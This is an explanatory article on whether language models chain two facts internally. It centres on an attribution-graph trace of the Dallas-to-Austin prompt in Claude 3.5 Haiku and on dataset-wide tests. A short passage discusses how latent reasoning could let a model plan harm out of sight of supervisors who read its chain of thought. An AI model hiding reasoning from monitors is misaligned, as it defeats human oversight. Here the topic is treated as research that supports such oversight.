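# Latent two-hop reasoning in language models: what one traced example and what dataset-wide tests show

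## What a latent two-hop answer is, and two kinds of claim about it

In latent two-hop reasoning, a language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) chains two facts internally without writing down the item that links them. The standard example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model can correctly continue with "Austin" without writing "Texas". The model may work out internally that the state is Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned, from the many texts that mention both cities, an association between Dallas and Austin strong enough to give the answer without using Texas. The output is "Austin" in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

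Some researchers study latent two-hop reasoning by tracing the computation behind a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found an internal Texas step working alongside a shortcut. Other researchers test large sets of prompts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested 45,595 two-hop prompts on Meta's LLaMA-2 models and found strong evidence of the two-step route for certain types of fact, but only moderate evidence on average. The two results mostly answer different questions, though they appear to disagree. Distinguishing those questions requires a little notation and some knowledge of how the networks work.

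### Notation

Yang and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and treat the relation as a function that takes the subject to the object. "The state containing" takes Dallas to Texas; "the capital of" takes Texas to Austin. With e1 for Dallas, r1 for "the state containing", e2 for Texas, r2 for "the capital of" and e3 for Austin, the single facts are r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the two-hop query is their composition:

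r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The middle item, e2, is the bridge entity. The prompt describes it ("the state containing Dallas") but does not name it. The function notation requires each relation to have one value, so Yang and colleagues used only facts whose object is the only one or the best known. The "best known" qualification matters even for Dallas, since Georgia and Oregon also have towns called Dallas.

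Each hop can also be prompted separately, with "the state containing Dallas is" and "the capital of Texas is". In this literature, a model "knows" a fact if it completes the one-hop prompt correctly, so the word describes only the model's output. Models quite often complete both one-hop prompts correctly but get the two-hop query wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with formalising this shortfall as the "compositionality gap". A test of composition has to check the single facts separately, because a wrong answer about Dallas is not evidence of a failure to compose if the model does not know the capital of Texas.

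### Inside the network

The models in these studies are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and pass them through a stack of layers. The smallest LLaMA 2 model used has 32 layers, and the largest LLaMA 3 model has 80. After each layer, the model holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position, called the hidden state at that position and layer. Attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) computations alternate in the stack. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) summarises that MLP layers process information within a position, while attention layers move information between positions. In these models, attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position determines the probability of each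 possible next token.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) single out two positions, t1 (the last token of e1) and t2 (the last token of the prompt). In the Dallas prompt these are "Dallas" and "is". The hidden state at "Dallas" can already draw on "the capital of the state containing", so the model has what it needs to retrieve Texas there. If the model does compose the facts, the natural sequence is that Texas forms at t1, attention carries it to t2, and later layers use it to retrieve Austin there. The layers run once, in a fixed order, for each output token, so if Texas forms in too late a layer, few layers remain for the second lookup.

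The cheapest way to look for Texas in a hidden state is vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. At the top of the stack the model turns a hidden state x into next-token probabilities in three steps. It normalises x, multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U)

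Vocabulary projection applies this final calculation to a hidden state from a lower layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "Texas" scores high at the position of "Dallas" in layer 20, the hidden state there probably has something to do with Texas. The method scores only single tokens, so a researcher looking for Stevie Wonder has to look for the first token of his name. It can also miss bridge entities. Biran and colleagues used a different way of reading hidden states and recovered bridge entities from early layers where the projection did not rank them near the top.

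Reading an internal state, by any method, does not show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the state, letting the computation continue, and observing the output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. Accurately reading a concept from a layer shows a correlation. If changing the layer changes the output, that supports a causal claim for the prompts and edits tested, but not the claim that researchers have found *the* mechanism. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of Texas for that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this answer if the model relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, though such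 an association may still contribute to the answer it gives without the swap.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is any route to e3 that bypasses e2. A subject-object shortcut links e1 directly to e3. For example, Dallas and Austin appear together in so many texts that a model can link one to the other directly. With a relation-object shortcut, the model ignores e1 and guesses a popular answer from the wording of the prompt. The phrase "the capital of the state containing" limits the answer to fifty cities, and a model that always guessed Sacramento would be right for every city in California, so it would score well on a test set with many Californian cities.

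Biran and colleagues look for both by deleting words. In their example, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They drop the song, leaving "the spouse of the performer is", and separately drop the first relation, leaving "the spouse of Imagine is". If the model still produces Yoko Ono for either prompt, they discard the query for that model.

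This filter can discard real two-hop computations, since a model could well make sense of the odd phrase "the spouse of Imagine" by way of John Lennon. It also lets some shortcuts through. A model may have seen the complete question and its answer in training, which *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) counts among the field's "spurious successes". Biran and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a model treats "capital of the state containing" as one relation that maps cities straight to capitals. Both shortcuts may depend on every word of the prompt, so deleting a few words does not expose them.

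A subtler problem is that some descriptions are common enough to work as names. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example of "17th US president", which a model may convert to Andrew Johnson about as directly as it reads the name itself. If so, a question about what day the 17th US president was born is closer to one hop than to two.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction may combine several of these routes, from simple word co-occurrence to multi-hop reasoning, so its answer to a given prompt may not be clearly either "composed" or "shortcut."

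### Existence claims and prevalence claims

An existence claim is a claim that a mechanism operates in at least one case. One well-verified case establishes it, and failures elsewhere don't refute it. How researchers found the case matters little if their check on it is strict. They can try a hundred prompts, keep the one that gave a clear picture, and still show that the mechanism exists. The check must be strict because one that passes 5% of prompts by luck will pass about five in a hundred even if the mechanism never operates. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and state that the selection is biased. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the older terms "idiographic" for research that characterises an individual case and "nomothetic" for research that draws general conclusions.

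A prevalence claim states the share of a defined set of cases in which a mechanism operates. It requires a population, a rule for sampling from it, a criterion for counting a case as positive, and a denominator.

The population here is a set of prompts together with a model. Results can differ a lot between similar-sounding sets of prompts. When Greenblatt restricted the questions to a subset of facts that seemed likely to be more salient, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The model part of the population is harder to define. Trott points out that the field has no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be, and that prompts add another source of variation.

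Biran and colleagues' experiments on the smallest LLaMA 2 model used 388 queries that it answered correctly and 351 that it answered incorrectly. They sampled up to 100 correct queries for each type of bridge entity and up to 50 incorrect ones, to make the two groups about the same size. The share of correct answers in this sample, a little over half, is therefore not the model's success rate.

The criterion needs a known error rate. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, write about experiments on human participants but intend the argument to cover other sampling units, and prompts fit well enough. They define prevalence as the proportion of a population that would give a true positive result in a particular test. If that proportion is γ, and the test gives false positives at a rate α, then the expected share of positive results is

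θ = (1 − γ)α + γ

which rearranges to γ = (θ − α)/(1 − α). Suppose that 55% of two-hop prompts pass some test for the bridge entity. If 5% of prompts without the mechanism would pass by luck, the prevalence is about 53%. If a quarter of them would, it is 40%. Cases in which the effect is real but too weak for the test go uncounted, so, as Ince and colleagues are careful to say, such a figure can only be a lower bound on how often the effect is there at all. Yang and colleagues make a similar allowance for their own measurements, which look for the two-step route in a few specific places when the real computation may be more spread out.

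The measured frequency of two-hop reasoning also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model is given 1,000 two-hop queries. It gets both single facts right for 400 of them, answers 100 of those 400 queries correctly, and shows a bridge-entity step in 60 of those 100 and in no others. The mechanism then operates in 6% of all queries, 15% of the queries for which the model gets both facts right, and 60% of those it also answers correctly. All three figures are correct, but a careless author could report any of them as "how often the model reasons in two hops" without giving the denominator.

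One traced prompt is not enough to estimate a figure of this sort. Studies of people can face the same limit. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* lists, among the limitations of the method of Ince and colleagues, that researchers cannot apply it to data from a single participant. Conversely, a low percentage over a whole dataset does not refute an existence claim.

### Why composition matters in practice

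Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston, and engineers changed that one fact in a model's parameters. A model that composes its facts would now answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, El Paso or any other Texan city. A model that had stored the link from Dallas to Austin separately would still answer "Austin" for Dallas, and the engineers would have to find and change every such link. Yang and colleagues conclude that if models recall complex facts whole, editing the basic facts can never be enough.

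Whether models can combine facts without writing out the steps also matters for oversight. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and people who supervise AI agents hope to catch bad plans by reading it. Balesni and colleagues reason that if models could not link even two facts without writing, the much longer reasoning behind a serious harm might have to appear in writing too. Their own experiments provide evidence against such a firm limit, because models often combined two facts silently when one came from their original training, though they failed when both were newly taught fictional facts. Newer models also do better. On Greenblatt's questions, which required an immediate answer, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, though there is a small chance that Gemini was sometimes reasoning in text that Greenblatt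 could not see. Balesni and colleagues doubt that two-hop puzzles can show how far supervisors can rely on a written chain of thought. They would rather have agents attempt realistic tasks while a second model monitors what they write.

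## One prompt traced: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin" with 98% probability. To find out whether it had identified Texas as an intermediate step, they built an approximate but more readable copy of the model and drew a diagram of how the copy arrives at "Austin". The diagram was only a hypothesis about Claude itself, so they tested it by changing the parts of the original model that the diagram pointed to and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

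### A readable copy of the model

The researchers need a copy because it is hard to explain what the model does in terms of single neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer typically responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A reader would learn very little from a list of the neurons active on the Dallas prompt.

The copy replaces the MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using units called features. Each feature belongs to one layer. It reads the hidden state there and, if it is active, contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If x(ℓ) is the hidden state that enters the MLP at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

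a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where W_enc(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training penalises both the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output and feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features inactive most of the time, and features that are rarely active tend to be ones a person can name. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and Lindsey and colleagues used the same size. On average, 235 features are active on each token.

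The reconstruction's normalised error on Haiku was 21.7%, so by this measure the features miss about a fifth of what the MLP layers output. Errors also build up from layer to layer when the copy runs by itself. On a small 18-layer research model, the best copy picked the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the prompts on which the original was most confident.

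The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing*. They run the original model on the prompt and, at every layer and token position, add to the copy the difference between the original's MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. These fixed corrections appear in the diagram as "error nodes". They also hold the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors used in normalisation at their values from the original model's run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as Claude on this prompt.

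The corrections force the exact match, so the copy could match Claude's answer even if it used a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the diagram can show. It can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. For some prompts, this leaves out everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that the model chose "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. They say they picked case studies where attention was not the crux. The Dallas prompt seems a reasonable choice, because the interesting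 part is the recall of two facts. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to attention.

### Drawing the graph

The diagram is called an attribution graph. Its inputs are the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes, its outputs are the most probable next tokens, and the active features lie in between. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two in the corrected copy. With attention and normalisation fixed, all direct influences between features are linear. The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is simply the sum of the edges that lead into it. If a feature that promotes "Austin" is active, a researcher can list which earlier features made it so and by how much.

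The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. With A now standing for the matrix of these scaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The A² term covers paths of two edges, the A³ term covers paths of three, and so on. If Dallas features supply half of the input to a Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplies 40% of the input to an "Austin" feature, the path's strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500.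 *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that the thresholds are arbitrary, and a pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

In the last step, the researchers manually label each feature, based on the text samples on which it fires and the tokens it promotes, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Lindsey and colleagues' "capital" supernode contains several features that fire on the word "capital", one that fires on words for "capital" in several languages, and one that fires in questions about state capitals and in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. If it included Austin features, the two-step story would be true by definition.

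Some features could fit in more than one group. One fires on landmarks in central Texas, so it could have gone into the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues placed it under "say Austin" because its most relevant effect on this prompt is promoting the token "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and say none of the automated methods they tried could replace it.

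Others have since tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes the Dallas prompt as an example and has a language model write four or five similar prompts with different content to test what the features respond to. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters units by which words in the prompt drive them and which answers they promote. It also scores labels by how well a language model can predict a cluster's behaviour from its label alone. For prompts about state capitals on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the output was 0.95 for the human label "Texas" but only 0.48 for the human label "state". These scores are for a different model with different units, so they don't show that the groups in Haiku are right, but they do suggest that "Texas" is one of the easier labels to get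 right.

### The paths from Dallas to Austin

After grouping, the graph for the Dallas prompt has six main supernodes: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The two beginning with "say" contain features that mainly promote certain output tokens.

In the first hop, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from the "state" features. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

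The second hop therefore looks more like two constraints adding up than like the lookup in a table of states and capitals that the notation r2(e2) = e3 might suggest. The "say a capital" features promote Sacramento as well as Austin, and the Texas features presumably promote other Texan words as well as Austin, so Austin gets support from both.

An edge in the graph also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call it a "shortcut" edge, and it is consistent with the model having learned an association between the two cities. They conclude that the model performs "genuine two-step reasoning internally, which coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". Retellings that describe only the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin omit the shortcut reasoning.

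The direct edge needs the same caution as the rest of the graph. A cross-layer feature can write to all later layers, so one edge may stand for a series of steps in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is Denmark. A layer-by-layer version of the copy, without cross-layer connections, showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. In the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this interaction. Similarly, part of the "direct" influence of Dallas on Austin might pass through a Texas step that the copy skips, though nobody has shown that it does.

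For the same reason, the simplified diagram does not reliably show where in the network each hop happens. Lindsey and colleagues note that they placed the boxes for convenience, so their positions need not match layers or tokens.

### Inhibiting one group at a time

Everything so far describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude itself to test whether it works the same way. One supernode at a time, they clamped its features to −2 times their normal activation and measured how the other supernodes and the output changed.

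Ameisen and colleagues found that setting the features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, and that researchers therefore have to overcompensate for the part they leave unchanged. They call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc".

The researchers also have to choose the last layer at which to apply the change. Up to that layer, they hold the MLP outputs at values computed in advance so that no feature's effect counts twice. After it, the model runs normally, except that attention patterns stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect, so the effect sizes probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. But Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured any intervention,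 so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features to 0% of their normal activity, while every other group, including "say a capital", stayed at 88% or more. The model's top answers became Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) and Springfield (3%), the capitals of New York, California and Illinois. The inhibition had evidently removed the information about which state the prompt meant but left the instruction to name a capital.

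Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The graph's two paths, one for the place and one for the kind of answer, can therefore be disturbed more or less independently in the real model.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, inhibiting Dallas will reduce Texas because the experiment uses the same linear weights that produced the edge. Effects further along are the real test, because the graph could easily be wrong about them. In the 18-layer research model, changes in the corrected copy and the original matched fairly well one layer after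 an intervention (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's actual answer.

The Dallas result is also weak evidence for two hops because the Dallas features feed both the Texas step and the direct shortcut to "Austin", so inhibiting them cuts off both routes. A model that used only the shortcut would also stop answering "Austin", and might also answer Albany or Sacramento instead. Separating the two routes requires changing the Texas features without changing the Dallas features.

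### Replacing Texas with another place

Lindsey and colleagues did this by replacing the Texas features with California features. They traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and found a graph of the same shape, with Oakland leading to California and California helping to promote Sacramento. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they clamped the Texas features to −2 times their normal activation and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt at a strength of +2. Although the prompt still named Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

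They repeated the experiment with four other places, using a separate prompt each time to find the features to inject. Texas stayed at −2 throughout.

| Features injected | City in the prompt they came from | Injection strength | Top answer on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2 | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8 | Victoria, 92% |
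| China | Shanghai | +8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8 | Constantinople, 93% |

The Georgia swap is probably more convincing than the California swap, which is the best known. Sacramento had already reached 33% when the researchers inhibited Dallas without adding any California features, so it seems to be one of the model's default answers when information about the state is missing. Some of the 97% in the California swap could come from that default. Atlanta was not among the leading answers in the earlier experiment, but it reached 78% when the researchers injected Georgia features, while Sacramento and Albany got 2% each. This is hard to explain unless the model used the injected state to choose the capital.

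As the second column shows, the British Columbia swap produced Victoria and the China swap produced Beijing, both capitals. The model apparently still used the "capital" part of the Dallas prompt and combined it with the new place. If the injected features had instead carried over the city from their original prompt, or the city people most associate with the place, the British Columbia swap should have produced Vancouver and the China swap might well have produced Shanghai.

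The three places that are not US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features "fit" less naturally into the mechanism that was active on the original prompt, which seems plausible because the prompt asks about a state. These three results are also a little harder to interpret, because at eight times a feature's usual activation, the hidden state may be quite unlike any that ordinary text produces. The results show that the later layers can turn a wide range of places into their capitals, but they are weaker evidence about what those layers do with an ordinary Texas signal.

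### What the swap adds to a decoded "Texas"

Looking for Texas with vocabulary projection would have taken less work, but a high score for "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" would fit the shortcut and two-hop accounts equally well.

An example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes this research, shows that a feature's readable concept can be misleading. On a prompt that the model answered with "Green", two features looked almost the same: both fired on the same token, sat in similar middle layers, promoted words related to green and responded to similar texts. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. Someone who had only read the features would have concluded that both contributed to the answer.

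Swapping the features is a stronger test than reading them because it tests a prediction that could easily fail. If the later layers use the Texas features to choose the capital, replacing them with Georgia features should produce "Atlanta". Damage to the network could also remove "Austin", but there would be no reason to expect "Atlanta" rather than another state capital or a word that is not a capital. All five swaps that Lindsey and colleagues report produced the matching capital. The Dallas features also remained active, so the shortcut from Dallas to Austin was still available but was not strong enough to keep "Austin" as the top answer. For this prompt, the swaps are good evidence that the place represented in the middle of the computation can determine the answer.

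It is much weaker evidence about how the model divides the work between its two routes when nobody interferes. The swap does not simply remove the Texas features. It drives them to −2 times their normal value, which pushes "say Austin" down harder than they normally push it up. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a "say Austin" feature normally receives 1 unit of input from the Texas features and 1.5 units directly from the Dallas features, and ignore everything else:

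normal run: 1 + 1.5 = 2.5

Texas features removed: 0 + 1.5 = 1.5

Texas features at −2: −2 + 1.5 = −0.5

In this example the direct route supplies 60% of the normal input, so the feature would stay active without any help from Texas, but the intervention at −2 still shuts it off. By the same arithmetic, the experiment would hide any direct route that supplies less than two thirds of the combined input. The researchers would see "Austin" vanish whether the Texas step normally supplied most of the input or just over a third. The injected features add to the problem because they also promote a rival answer.

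An experiment at strength zero, which switches the Texas features off and injects nothing, would come closer to measuring the share by showing how much of the 98% remains. But the features don't capture everything the model represents, and some of its information about Texas may lie in the error nodes, which the experiment would leave unchanged. If the model still answered "Austin", it would be hard to tell whether the answer came from the shortcut or from information about Texas that the features missed.

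There may be no single correct figure for how much each route contributes. If each route is strong enough to produce "Austin" by itself, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that counts only necessary routes would count neither. Ameisen and colleagues raise this problem for their method in general. They argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could do without it, especially when several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, which they say they often see.

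## How far the traced example extends to other prompts and models

Lindsey and colleagues present the Dallas result mainly as an existence proof. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but say they cannot guarantee it. They also warn that, even in their successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. In the Dallas graph, for example, they noticed a late-layer feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure, and their simplified diagram omits this one.

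To find out how common the Texas step is, researchers would need to trace many two-hop prompts that weren't chosen for their clear graphs. They have done some of this on a small open model, but the method is slow and its results are hard to count.

### What the quarter of prompts measures

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgment of how often the tool they built worked, not an estimate of how often the model reasons in two steps. It covers prompts of every kind. Their case studies include rhyming poems, sums, requests for harmful content and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), and most of these don't involve chaining two facts.

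When tracing fails to find a mechanism on a prompt, the model may still have used it and the tool may have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it, and found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the transcoder may have no features for those words, or that the model may not always plan. Similarly, if the graph for a two-hop prompt contained no bridge entity, researchers wouldn't know whether the model had skipped that step or the tool had missed it.

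The selection of cases casts less doubt on the claim that two-hop reasoning occurs at all. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case as interesting. If they kept to this, they did not choose the Texas example from many prompts because the swap worked on it. They selected for clear graphs, which probably come more often from short prompts about familiar things.

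Analyzing the graphs is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. Even at one hour each, the 45,595 prompts that Yang and colleagues tested would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work.

### Where the copy falls short

On average, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku misses about a fifth of the MLP layers' output, but it can miss much more on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that the model refuses. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

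That prompt is unusual, but part of the problem also applies to ordinary facts. Ameisen and colleagues say their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. The transcoder has several features for Texas, probably because Texas appears in a great deal of training text. If a prompt asks where a minor novelist's husband was born, the transcoder may have no feature for the husband. The model could still identify him internally, but that step would be hidden in the error nodes. A collection of successful traces would therefore over-represent famous people and places. Models may also compose facts most reliably in those cases, or have the strongest shortcuts for them.

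Counting a step across prompts is also difficult because features are often narrower than the concepts of interest, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to be narrower in larger transcoders. A prompt about El Paso might therefore activate different Texas features from the Dallas prompt, and a researcher who searched only for the features in the Dallas graph could wrongly conclude that the step was missing. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem for one prompt but must be repeated for each new one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

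Graphs also show only active features by default, but sometimes a feature matters because it keeps another switched off. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. If this kind of suppression affects the answer to a two-hop question, the graph will not show it unless the researcher already suspects which inactive feature to add.

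In arithmetic, researchers can check feature labels over a whole domain. Ameisen and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The wider test supported the general picture from the trace, in which one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the total. It also exposed numerous labelling mistakes. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These mistakes came from labelling features using text samples, which is also how Lindsey and colleagues labelled the Texas features. The successful swaps give some protection against badly wrong Texas labels, but not against labels that are slightly too broad or too narrow.

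### Tests that cannot fail

The copy may not share the model's mechanisms, so the graph might show Dallas influencing "say Austin" through Texas when the model has no such indirect effect. Lindsey and colleagues call this problem "mechanistic unfaithfulness".

Interventions in the original model should reveal mismatches between the model and the graph. But constrained patching holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so the interventions can reveal mismatches only in later layers. For example, if researchers inhibit the Dallas features in layers 1 to 12 (the numbers are invented), a Texas feature in layer 10 receives only the direct effect of the inhibition, so the result for that feature is bound to agree with the graph.

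A Texas feature in layer 20 provides a real test of the graph because the MLPs in layers 13 to 19 run normally. Mechanisms that the graph misses could overwhelm the direct effect, or an indirect effect that it predicts could fail to appear. The drop in the Texas features' activation when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features may be partly a product of the method, depending on which layers the features are in. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer, which avoid this problem because the answer comes after the last patched layer. These changes are also easier to interpret than changes in a group of features.

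Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the results of interventions. For pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. This makes graphs a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still need to test the ones they care about. Errors built up over later layers even with larger transcoders, which, if anything, did worse, especially at predicting the size of the changes.

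### Why attention moves the information

The Dallas graph treats attention as frozen, so it cannot show why the last position attends to "Dallas". On some other prompts, the same limitation makes the graph almost useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph shows little more than that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

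Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap with what they call QK attributions. A transformer layer has many attention heads, each of which scores how strongly one position should draw on another. If x_q is the hidden state at the position that draws the information and x_k is the hidden state at the position it might draw from, the score is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a matrix that belongs to the head. The two hidden states can each be written approximately as a sum of features. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms for a bias and for the part of each hidden state that the features miss. A researcher can then list the pairs that contributed most to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, so they can tell which heads are worth examining.

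For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally" for those heads, the model guessed generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect, and they suspect that heads in later layers compensate when an earlier one stops attending to the name. For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found heads that attend to features marking an answer as correct, a part of the computation that was missing from the earlier graph.

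QK attributions could show which features at "is" and "Dallas" lead a head to connect the two positions in the Dallas prompt. They would not fully explain the connection, because positions compete for a head's attention and the explanation may also depend on why the head ignored "state" or "capital". Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand. They also replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild the hidden states from features, so the influences that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. Those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question. QK attributions therefore make the trace of a single prompt more complete, but they do not show whether the model handles other prompts the same way.

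### Fifty states on an open model

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run these experiments on Claude, but they can run similar ones on open models with public tools. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. They began with the Dallas prompt, on which Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 30%, compared with 98% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

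Their program automatically groups features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts. It placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Two scores measure how much of the graph the groups cover. Completeness, the share of the input to the nodes that comes from grouped features, weighted by influence on the answer, was 0.83. Replacement, the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that flows through grouped features the whole way, was 0.53, so nearly half of that influence passes through something the groups leave out. A public graph labelled by hand scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features, and larger selections tend to score higher.

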